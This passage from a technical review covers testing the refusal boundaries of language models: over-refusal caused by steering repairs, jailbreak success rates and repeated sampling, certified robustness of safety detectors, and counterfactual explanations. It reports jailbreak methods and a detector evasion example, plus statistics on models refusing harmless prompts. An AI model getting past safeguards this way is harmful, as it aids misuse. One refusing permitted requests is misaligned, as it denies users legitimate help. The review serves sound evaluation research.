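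Results for different kinds of rewording support the same conclusion. Mistral's confusion rate was highest, at 64%, for prompts that shared many characters with the original but had changed in meaning. A different decision is easiest to justify for these prompts. The finding is tentative because that group contained only about 14 refusals.

The similarity filter probably lets such changes through. It requires a cosine similarity of only 0.60 between a rewording and its original. That cutoff missed all 56 changes of meaning in Frias's audit, although the two systems' scores may not be directly comparable. The filter also compares rewordings only with the original, so two rewordings that each score 0.60 against the original could score as low as −0.28 against each other.

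Keyword labels add errors. They count "Sorry for the delay, here is the answer" as a refusal and miss a polite change of subject. If they wrongly marked 1% of Mistral's answers as refusals, about 100 of its refusals would be false, or a fifth of the total. Single runs are also unreliable for prompts near the boundary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an average flip rate of 7.8% between runs of the same prompt at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

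A simpler measure would avoid most of these problems. An investigator could run each prompt several times, label the responses using a judge that people have checked, and report how often two valid paraphrases of the same request get different decisions.

### Repairing one failure without blocking its neighbors

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) test both sides of the boundary around known failures. They ran eight open-weight models on 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections. They then used a safety classifier, an automated ranking and manual review to select 50 clearly harmful responses per model, 400 in total.

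A language model generates 29 neighbors for each failed prompt. Nineteen keep the harmful request but change its wording, language, spelling or punctuation. Five keep the prompt's structure but ask for something harmless, and another five use its alarming words in a harmless question. A well-repaired model refuses the original prompt and its 19 harmful neighbors but still answers the ten harmless ones.

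Before any repair, four of the models refused 18 to 40% of the harmful prompts. Those percentages include the original prompt, which each model had answered when Canesse and colleagues selected it. The refusal boundary therefore passes close to many of these failures, and rewording a prompt can turn an answer into a refusal. Because the researchers chose prompts on which the model had failed, we should expect it to do better on some of their neighbors. The result doesn't show how large an edit is needed, since the neighbors' distances from the original weren't measured.

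All four repair methods add a refusal steering vector to the model's activations. AST adds it on every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the activations resemble those of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the amount for each prompt. The table gives averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered |
|---|---|---|
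| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |

A test that used only harmful prompts would rank AST first, even though AST makes the models refuse almost half of the harmless neighbors. General ability tests can miss such refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST reduced accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by only 0.07 percentage points, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbors answered from 97.1% to 70.8%.

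The type of over-refusal also varies. With AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the harmful prompt's structure. On Gemma 3 4B, CAST caused more refusals of harmless prompts that shared the harmful prompt's words. A test with only one kind of harmless neighbor could miss much of the over-refusal.

The methods may rank differently on larger models. On Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AST preserved 94.5% of harmless answers and AlphaSteer 74.8%, but AST corrected fewer harmful responses. Canesse and colleagues found that neighborhoods written by a second language model gave the same overall ranking on the four smaller models, so the choice of generator matters less for those models.

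The results don't quite show how far the repair of a single failure extends, because each method learns from a whole collection of prompts and is then tested around all 50 of a model's failures. Measuring this would require fitting a repair to one failure and testing it on neighbors that weren't used in the fitting.

The refusal labels appear fairly reliable. The classifier agreed with the majority of three people on 92.6% of 202 responses, but it missed 11 of the 78 that people considered refusals. It also doesn't check whether an answer is useful, so if steering made a model answer a harmless question with nonsense, that would count as a preserved answer.

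### What a success rate leaves out

Researchers usually summarize a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds at least once. This rate depends on the judge, the number of attempts and the choice of requests.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on how responses are judged. They tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase such as "sorry" counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response gave specific and convincing help. For one target model, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, which keyword matching had counted as harmful assistance.

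The number of attempts matters because requests differ in how close they are to the boundary. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of harmful requests on a single attempt. The first always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the others. The second complies with every request 20% of the time. After 49 attempts per request, an attacker has still succeeded on only 20% of requests to the first model, but on almost 100% of requests to the second.

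Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect in Llama 2. The average success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, but at higher temperatures more requests had a small chance of success, so the success rate after 49 attempts rose. They also sent each of 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature 50 times, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about as many attempts, and below 60% for most of the others. The two experiments used different judges, but they suggest that repetition accounts for much of the apparent success of some jailbreaks.

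Some of those 160 prompts weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten in the political category and judged that complying with only one would clearly violate the developer's policy. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts may simply mean that the model answers harmless questions.

Attack success rates also leave out how the model responds to harmless requests. Even two rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, don't measure the distance to the boundary between refusing and complying. Establishing a limit that holds for all possible attacks would require a proof.

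The usual threshold of 0.5 is also a poor choice for harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 once each, and none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one success for half of them, while an informal manual review found about 42%. The model probably refused many of these requests much more than half the time, but an attacker may need only one harmful answer. A threshold of 1% would fit this risk better, but showing with 95% confidence that a request's success rate is below 1% takes 299 refusals in a row.

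## Certifying that no boundary lies nearby

A certificate can rule out a nearby flip, which a failed search can't do. For text, the certified radius is usually a number of tokens. A radius of three means that replacing any three or fewer tokens with any others can't change the output.

Certificates for large language models rarely apply to the model as people use it. Most apply to a smoothed model, which runs the original model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and averages the results. The original model's output might still change after one small edit to the prompt. Most certificates also cover only classifiers, such as a safety detector that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, not models that write free text.

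### Early certificates for word substitutions

In 2019, Jia and colleagues certified small text classifiers using interval bounds. Each word had a list of allowed substitutes, and a program computed lower and upper bounds on every number inside the network that held for any combination of substitutes. If the lower bound on the right label's score was above the upper bound on every other label's score, no combination could change the prediction. The method certifies the model itself, but the intervals tend to widen at every layer and become too loose to be useful in large networks.

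SAFER, a method published in 2020, smoothed the classifier instead. It ran the classifier on many copies of the input, each with words randomly replaced by synonyms, and took the majority label. This needs only the model's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. The general technique, randomized smoothing, had already produced certificates for image classifiers by adding random noise to the pixels.

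### Deriving a radius from masked tokens

The simplest smoothing certificate for text hides tokens instead of substituting other tokens for them. Let f be a detector that returns 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. A program makes many copies of a prompt x and masks each token in each copy independently with probability b. The smoothed score p is the average of f over these copies. The smoothed detector labels the prompt harmful if p is at least a threshold, here 0.5.

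Now suppose an opponent replaces d tokens of x to make a new prompt x′. Imagine masking the same positions in both prompts. With probability b^d, the masks cover all d changed positions, so the two masked prompts are identical and f gives the same result on both. In the remaining cases, at least one changed token is visible, and in the worst case f drops from 1 to 0 every time. These cases have probability 1 − b^d, so the score of x′ is at least

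p − (1 − b^d).

The table shows this guaranteed score for p = 0.95 and b = 0.9.

| Tokens changed | Chance that masks cover them all | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.481 |

The certified radius is therefore five changes. Six changes might not flip the detector, but the proof doesn't rule out a flip. The proof requires no knowledge of how the detector works, and it holds whichever tokens are changed and whatever replaces them.

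However, a high score is hard to achieve at this masking rate. With b = 0.9, a 20-token prompt has on average only two visible tokens, and about 12% of its copies are blank. A sensible detector wouldn't label a blank prompt harmful, so the score can't exceed 0.88. A score of 0.95 requires a prompt of at least 29 tokens. A high score is more plausible for the topic of a long news article, which many different words reveal, than for a short request.

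### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning to other kinds of noise in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. For each altered copy z that the noise could produce, they compare its probability under the original prompt with its probability under the changed one. The worst detector consistent with the measured score p flags the copies that are common for the original prompt but rare for the changed one, so that its score falls as far as possible after the change.

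Finding that detector is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs items with given weights and values into a bag of fixed capacity. Each copy z is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original prompt, its value is its probability under the changed prompt, and the capacity is p. The task is to fill the bag exactly while keeping the total value as low as possible. If the program can pack fractions of items, the solution is to pack them in increasing order of value divided by weight.

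Masking produces only two groups of items. Copies in which a changed token is visible can't come from the changed prompt, so they have no value. Their total weight is 1 − b^d. Copies in which masks cover all the changes are equally likely under both prompts. The program packs the first group, which adds no value, and fills the remaining p − (1 − b^d) from the second. This gives the same bound as before. If we know only p about the detector, no method can prove a better bound, because the packed items describe a possible detector that reaches this one.

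Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary produces more groups, but the procedure is the same. Random replacement guarantees a radius at least as large as masking does when the scores are equal and the noise is at levels used in practice. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the two radii are nearly always equal.

### Radii measured on safety detectors

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 50 short harmful requests from a public collection. They altered each token with probability 0.1, had one model repair the text, and asked another, the detector, whether the request was safe. With random replacement, the average radius was 2.02 tokens with GPT-4o as the detector, 1.86 with Llama-2-7B, 1.54 with Llama-3-8B and 1.02 with Vicuna-7B.

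These radii depend on a detection threshold of 0.000046. At that threshold, a radius of two means that after any two replacements, the detector would still flag at least roughly one in 22,000 altered copies. To use the detector, an operator would have to run tens of thousands of altered copies of every prompt and treat a few flags as a sign of harm. The next table shows how the average radius over three of the detectors changes as the threshold rises.

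| Threshold | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for masking explains the zeros. Even if the detector flags nearly every copy, the guaranteed score after one change is at most b, which is 0.1 here. Image certificates don't have this problem because noisy copies of two similar images overlap so much that a score of 0.6 can support a large radius at a threshold of 0.5.

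A higher masking rate raises that ceiling but hides more of the words that make a request harmful. Suppose K tokens carry the harmful meaning and the detector never flags a copy in which all K are masked. The score p is then at most 1 − b^K, so the guaranteed score after d changes is at most b^d − b^K. Chen and colleagues estimated that K averages about three for their requests. With K = 3 and one change, this bound peaks at 0.385, when b is about 0.58, so no masking rate could certify even one change at a threshold of 0.5. A model that repairs the text can sometimes guess the missing words, which loosens this limit.

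The detector's threshold was chosen by running 100,000 altered copies of harmless prompts. If the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, its true false-alarm rate on that prompt was below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. These results don't independently test how often the detector would flag other harmless prompts, because the same prompts were used to set the threshold.

A certificate also requires a precise estimate of p. At b = 0.1, the detector can miss at most about one copy in 100 for masking to certify two changes, one in 1,000 for three, and one in 18,500 for four. The researchers therefore ran a million copies of each harmful prompt, and computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs. Each certificate uses a 99% confidence limit for p, so across 50 prompts the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 39%.

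In a second experiment, designed for attacks that append text to a prompt, the average radius for the Llama-3-8B detector was 6.41. The program left the first ten tokens unaltered, added padding to the end, and altered each token after the first ten with probability 0.25. The radius counts replacements among the tokens after the first ten, and it doesn't mean that someone could safely append six tokens of their choice. It is larger partly because the detector always receives the start of a short request, which often contains most of its meaning. If the noise hides everything after the first ten tokens, the certified radius becomes infinite, but only because the detector no longer receives the rest of the prompt.

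Strong search left most of the deterministic defenses that Chen and colleagues tested with almost no robustness. Against defenses that add random noise, the same search failed more often, and 62 to 88% of the responses were still refusals. But noise also makes it harder for a search to tell which edits help, so these figures may overstate how robust the defenses are. In one case, the masking detector accepted a harmful question followed by "do not answer this question". Someone could argue that this addition makes the prompt harmless, which is another reason to limit the radius for appended text.

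### Synonyms, insertions and deletions

Masking damages sentences, so models often make mistakes on the masked copies. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms instead. It first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and discards the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies with random synonym substitutions, groups them by the similarity of their embeddings, and keeps only the largest group for the vote. The table compares its average certified radii for GPT-3.5 with those of two earlier methods: RanMASK, which masks words, and SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in the masks.

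| Task | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Topics of news articles | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

These numbers aren't strict worst-case radii. The proof multiplies the possible drop in the score by a factor γ, which is the highest chance that the prediction differs when a changed word remains visible. Nobody can measure that worst case directly, so Wang, Jin and colleagues use the model's score on the original text instead and assume that this score is independent of which words are visible. In the earlier masking example, this substitution would raise the guaranteed score after six changes from 0.481 to 0.505, which would certify a sixth change that the strict bound does not allow.

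The proof seems to have another gap. It treats two filled-in sentences as identical whenever the program has hidden all the changed words, but a synonym for a hidden word depends on the original word. The radius also applies to the shortened text, so the certificate doesn't cover edits to the full text that change which words the language model rates as important.

Certificates for substitutions also don't cover prompts with added or removed words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers these changes by deleting tokens at random instead of masking them. Two prompts of different lengths can become identical after deletions, and the proof relies on this overlap.

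In the simplest case, the program deletes each token with a fixed probability b. If an opponent inserts d tokens, the program deletes all of them with probability b^d, and what remains has the same distribution as the shortened copies of the original. The new score is therefore at least b^d × p. With p = 0.95 and b = 0.9, it stays above 0.5 for up to six insertions. If the opponent removes d tokens, the score is at least 1 − (1 − p)/b^d, which stays above 0.5 for up to 21 removals. Replacing a token is a removal plus an insertion, and the bound is the same as for masking, which allows up to five replacements. The certified radius for any mixture of edits is the smallest of the three limits, five. This is no larger than the radius for masking, but it also covers insertions and removals.

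Huang and colleagues use a higher deletion rate for longer texts because these can lose a larger share of their words and still be understandable. Their rule keeps roughly the same number of tokens whatever the length, except in short texts, where a minimum deletion rate applies. On four classification tasks with RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than current chatbots, their method increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with earlier methods. Accuracy on unedited texts fell by at most 2 percentage points.

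The median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text, this corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

Certificates for different parts of an input can't simply be combined. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider safety filters that read both text and images. They show that changing both at once can flip the filter's decision even when each change stays within its own certified radius. They therefore derive a single certificate that covers text and images together.

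### Guarantees for random rewordings

A worst-case proof covers every prompt within a given distance, including prompts that people are unlikely to write. A statistical guarantee limits how often the model fails on prompts drawn at random from some source, such as a paraphrasing program. It can apply to much larger edits, but it allows some failures.

Suppose a program draws 300 independent rewordings of a prompt and the model handles all of them correctly. A model that failed on 1% of rewordings would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so, as with the earlier run of 299 refusals, the result limits the failure rate to about 1% at 95% confidence. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) proves a version of this bound that holds even if the auditor stops after any number of draws, as long as every draw has succeeded. After a single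 failure, its guarantee drops to zero, whereas a standard confidence interval still gives an upper limit of about 1.6% for one failure in 300.

If the program could produce 100,000 rewordings with equal probability, a failure rate of 1% could still mean up to 1,000 flips, and an adversarial search would look for those. The guarantee also doesn't apply to rewordings from another source, such as real users.

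Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive a guarantee of this kind for random typos and changes of format. They found that such changes often shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction as well as scattering them. They certify an example if its margin is large enough to absorb both the average shift and the scatter. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, their main test requires the margin left after the shift to exceed about three standard deviations.

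They also trained a simple correction that predicts the shift and subtracts it. The next table shows the average share of test examples that received a certificate.

| Model | Format changes, before → after | Typos and other text changes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% → 17.4% | 20.7% → 29.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9% → 36.4% | 8.8% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.4% → 55.7% | 32.4% → 63.8% |

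When Zhou and colleagues checked the certified examples on altered prompts, the models got nearly all of them right. Unlike smoothing, the correction needs only one run per prompt. However, it usually lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts. The average drop was 2.9% for Qwen with the correction for format changes and 16.4% for Llama with the correction for text changes. The researchers selected tasks on which random changes did some harm, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

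Other recent work certifies language models over whole collections of prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability of an unwanted output for one prompt, then repeats this for 300 randomly drawn prompts per task. For each of five models, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky. Because this figure is a lower limit, it can prove that a model is unsafe on many prompts but not that it is safe on the rest.

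*Lumos* (2025) uses BEAVER's limits to bound the average probability that a model reveals private data. With 50 prompts per test, the bounds averaged 0.39 to 0.90 for a Llama model and 0.52 to 0.76 for a Qwen model. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which model is safer. Rare behavior is even harder to certify this way. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sample with no harmful outputs gives a lower bound of zero on their probability, which holds for any model.

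A statistical certificate also stops being valid when the system changes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a judge that monitors another model's responses, but the bound assumes that the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and mix of user prompts stay the same. A change to any of these requires computing the bound again.

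Some guarantees carry over to reworded inputs only under a strong assumption. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) studies conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The guarantee still holds for randomly paraphrased inputs if a paraphrase of a paraphrase has the same distribution as a paraphrase of the original. Real paraphrasing programs may not satisfy this assumption, because they often keep some of the input's wording, and small changes in meaning can build up over successive rewrites.

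### The embedding gap

Another way to cover full paraphrases is to certify a region of embedding space instead of a number of token changes. A verifier takes a region around a sentence's embedding and tries to prove that a classifier gives every point in it the same label. The proof can cover infinitely many points, but almost none of them are embeddings of real sentences. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between geometric regions and the meanings they are supposed to represent.

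Their main example is a chatbot that must recognize when someone asks whether it is human, as proposed laws would require. People can ask this in countless ways, such as "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A small region around that question's embedding is easier to verify but may contain no other way of asking it. A larger region includes more paraphrases, but the classifier is less likely to give every point in it the same label, and sentences with other meanings may fall inside. When the researchers used a language model to rephrase the question, one of the results was a question about whether the listener enjoys conversations. If the embedding of that sentence lies in the verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

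Casadio and colleagues chose better regions by generating paraphrases of each sentence, embedding them, and drawing a box around the resulting points, rotated to fit them more closely. These boxes were easier to verify than regions of fixed shape around single sentences and contained more unseen paraphrases. Both the size and the shape of the boxes contributed to the improvement. Training the classifier on difficult points inside the boxes made more of the boxes verifiable.

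The boxes can't correct errors in the embeddings. In the earlier Fulbright example, the negated sentence was closer to the original than an affirmative rewording was, so any sphere centered on the original that includes the rewording also includes the negation. The proof covers only the classifier that reads the embeddings, so it can't show that the embedding model has placed two opposite sentences close together.

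### Why a few tokens don't cover a paraphrase

Token certificates avoid the embedding gap because every prompt they cover is an actual sequence of tokens. But the number of edits is still a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Two edits reverse the earlier instruction, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness": changing "Withhold" to "Administer" and "from" to "to". The faithful paraphrase "Nobody who says their chest feels tight should get the study drug" is 12 word edits away. It also has a different number of words, so a certificate for substitutions alone wouldn't cover it at any radius.

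Certifying many paraphrases separately doesn't solve this, because each certificate would cover only the prompts within a few edits of one paraphrase. A user could still choose a wording that none of the certificates covers.

A radius can also be too large. If replacing K tokens can remove the harmful meaning of a request, a detector that judges every nearby prompt correctly can't have a radius above K − 1. Chen and colleagues estimated that this limit averages 2.12 for their requests, slightly above the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o. When they used GPT-4o to repair masked text for the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius rose to 2.76. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even after someone has replaced the words that made it harmful, so the detector may have been certified to flag some harmless prompts.

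Certifying a radius of 12 edits around the study-drug instruction would cover the paraphrase, but it would also prove that the model responds the same way whether it is told to withhold the drug or to administer it.

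## Explaining a model's behavior by the edits that change it

An edit that flips a model's behavior can also serve as an explanation of that behavior. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such edits to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a rejected loan applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 a year instead of £30,000. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the lender's software or the lender to disclose it.

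### The closest input with a different output

A counterfactual explanation describes the closest input on which a model would have produced a different output. For an input x, a model f and a distance d, that input is

x* = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The distance from x to x* is the minimum adversarial distortion D from the first section. For a language model that samples its responses, f(x) can stand for the most likely behavior on x.

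To find a counterfactual with a particular output y′, Wachter and colleagues minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes outputs that miss the target, and the second penalizes distance from the original. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. This method works well for numerical inputs such as income, which can change gradually. Prompts change by whole words or characters, so they usually need the search methods described earlier.

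A counterfactual is valid if the model produces the different output when given the edited input. It is minimal if no input closer to the original produces that output, and plausible if the edited input could occur in practice.

A search can easily satisfy the first two criteria and fail the third. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each student's prediction to equal the overall average. For a student with a grade average of 3.7, one search returned a grade average of −1.6. Adversarial images are also counterfactuals under the formula above, but a person learns little about why the network chose its label from a barely visible pattern of altered pixels.

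### Why the same output can have several explanations

The impossible grade average came from the choice of distance. The search measured squared changes in raw units, so one point of grade average counted the same as one exam point, although exam scores vary much more. Dividing each squared change by a measure of how much that feature varies gave different explanations for the same students and network. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the unscaled distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 1.5 and an almost unchanged exam score. The scaled distance gave one with a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.

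Even with a fixed distance measure, two counterfactuals may tie for closest. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of pounds to five times their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years in the job scores 40. They could reach 50 by earning £10,000 more or by staying two more years. If the distance measure counts these changes as equal, both are closest counterfactuals. The first suggests that the applicant's income was too low, and the second that they hadn't been in the job long enough.

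A combination of £5,000 and one year would also work. It is just as far away if distance is the sum of the changes, but closer if distance is the sum of their squares. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each absolute change by the feature's typical deviation from its median, then adding the results, because this tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. They also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, because a single one might depend on something the person can't change, even though another route to approval exists.

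A feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still affect the prediction. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged because the search found a closer way to reach the target, so their predictions may still have depended on race.

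### Models' explanations of their own boundaries

An investigator can also ask a language model to name the edit that would have changed its answer. The investigator can easily check whether the edit is valid, meaning that it does change the answer, by running the model on the edited input in a new conversation. Checking whether the edit is minimal is much harder, because the investigator has to know the closest input that gets a different answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by using tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all.

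In the income task, a model receives a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. The other two tasks ask whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 possible houses) and whether a patient has heart disease (1,936 possible patients). The researchers recorded each model's answer for every possible input, which gave them its complete decision boundary. The answers didn't need to be correct, because they compared each model only with itself.

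They then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would change, and looked up its recorded answer to the revised version. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. The excess distance is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

or how much farther the model's edit went than the smallest edit that would have worked. The table gives averages over seven models. Excess distance covers only the valid edits.

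| Task | Valid when asked for any edit | Excess distance | Valid when asked for the smallest edit | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any edit, they usually made much larger changes than necessary. An excess of 0.13 in the income task is equivalent to changing someone's age by an extra 20 years. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That edit is valid, but it shows only that the model expects large houses to be expensive.

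When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually made edits too small to reach the boundary. On the income task, validity ranged from 10% for a DeepSeek-R1 model to 67% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Averaged over all tasks and models, 15% of the edits were exactly minimal, which was about half of the valid ones. This suggests that many small edits succeeded only because the original input was already next to the boundary.

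Mayne and colleagues considered several possible reasons for these failures. An unstable boundary doesn't seem to be the main one, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The models that reasoned before answering could also calculate the distance, since they chose the closest of four inputs at least 98% of the time.

The most likely cause is that the models didn't predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt at such a prediction. The model often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling it to predict its answer to at least five candidate edits raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

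### Feedback and model size

The models in this experiment couldn't test their edits before submitting them. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a method called iFlip that adds this step. A language model edits a text so that a separate classifier will change its label to a chosen target. If the edit fails, the language model receives feedback and revises the edit. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the label, or a critique written by the language model. The process stops at the first success or after a set number of revisions.

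The next table compares the version of iFlip that uses written feedback to a method that prompts the language model only once. Llama 3.3 70B made the edits in both cases. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited texts.

| Task | Labels changed, one attempt | Similarity | Labels changed, iFlip | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.90 |
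| Topics of news articles | 42% | 0.71 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, editing the first | 40% | 0.90 | 57% | 0.82 |

Feedback made the edits valid more often, but it also made them larger on the news and inference tasks. iFlip doesn't search for a smaller edit after it finds one that works. An investigator could use bisection to do so, provided the intermediate texts still made sense. The classifier was BERT, a much smaller and older language model, so these results show the value of feedback in a search, not how well a model can identify its own boundary.

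*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on their own predictions. Each model classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, made a minimal edit intended to change its own answer, and then classified the edited text. The success rate rose by an average of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because the rate can't exceed 100% and the six doublings from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters already account for about 72 points.

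Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. The difference may come partly from the tasks. Replacing "terrible" with "great" is an obvious way to change the sentiment of a review, while the income task requires a model to know the age at which its own answer changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also compared much smaller models. They measured only how much of the original text remained, not excess distance, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would change the label of an ordinary text.

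They also found that an explanation can look more reasonable to people while describing the model's behavior less accurately. In one condition, the model had to identify the evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as relevant, but they changed its answer less often.

### Investigating unexpected behavior

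Classification tasks have a fixed set of outputs, but much of what people want explained about language models is unusual behavior in ordinary conversations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such behavior and test explanations for it. It works as follows when producing data for evaluation:

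1. The program takes thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each from the model under study.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior, which then stays fixed.
3. An agent running on the same Claude model proposes causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the program samples 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question about each one.
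4. Five independent judgments score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The program keeps the investigation if the average is at least 8 out of 10.

One investigation began when a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described each step correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

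| Parameter names | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min (original) | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The agent concluded that names suggesting the limits of a range make Gemma respond as if the code used one, even though it does something else. The mistake was just as common (93%) when the function appeared without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did only reduced the mistake to 73%. With 30 responses per edit, the differences among the lowest rows of the table could be due to chance, but the drop from 87% to those rows couldn't.

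The renaming experiments also include a real near tie between explanations. Replacing only `max` with `a` almost eliminates the mistake, and so does replacing only `min` with `offset`. An investigator who tried just one of these edits might blame whichever name it replaced.

Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments, rather than the agent's written explanations, as ground truth. They turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the results in between. Discarding these results reduces labeling errors but doesn't eliminate them. If an edit really lowered a rate from 65% to 35%, the measured change would still be 15 points or less about 11% of the time, and the true claim would be labeled false.

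Three filters remove many of the remaining problems. One discards claims with a vague mechanism. Another has an agent redo the edit from a written description and discards claims whose result doesn't recur. The third discards edits that changed several things at once. Filtering the claims and balancing the true and false ones reduced the set for Gemma from 4,433 claims to 1,294. Results on this set apply only to behavior with a fairly clear cause.

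### Predicting the effect of an edit

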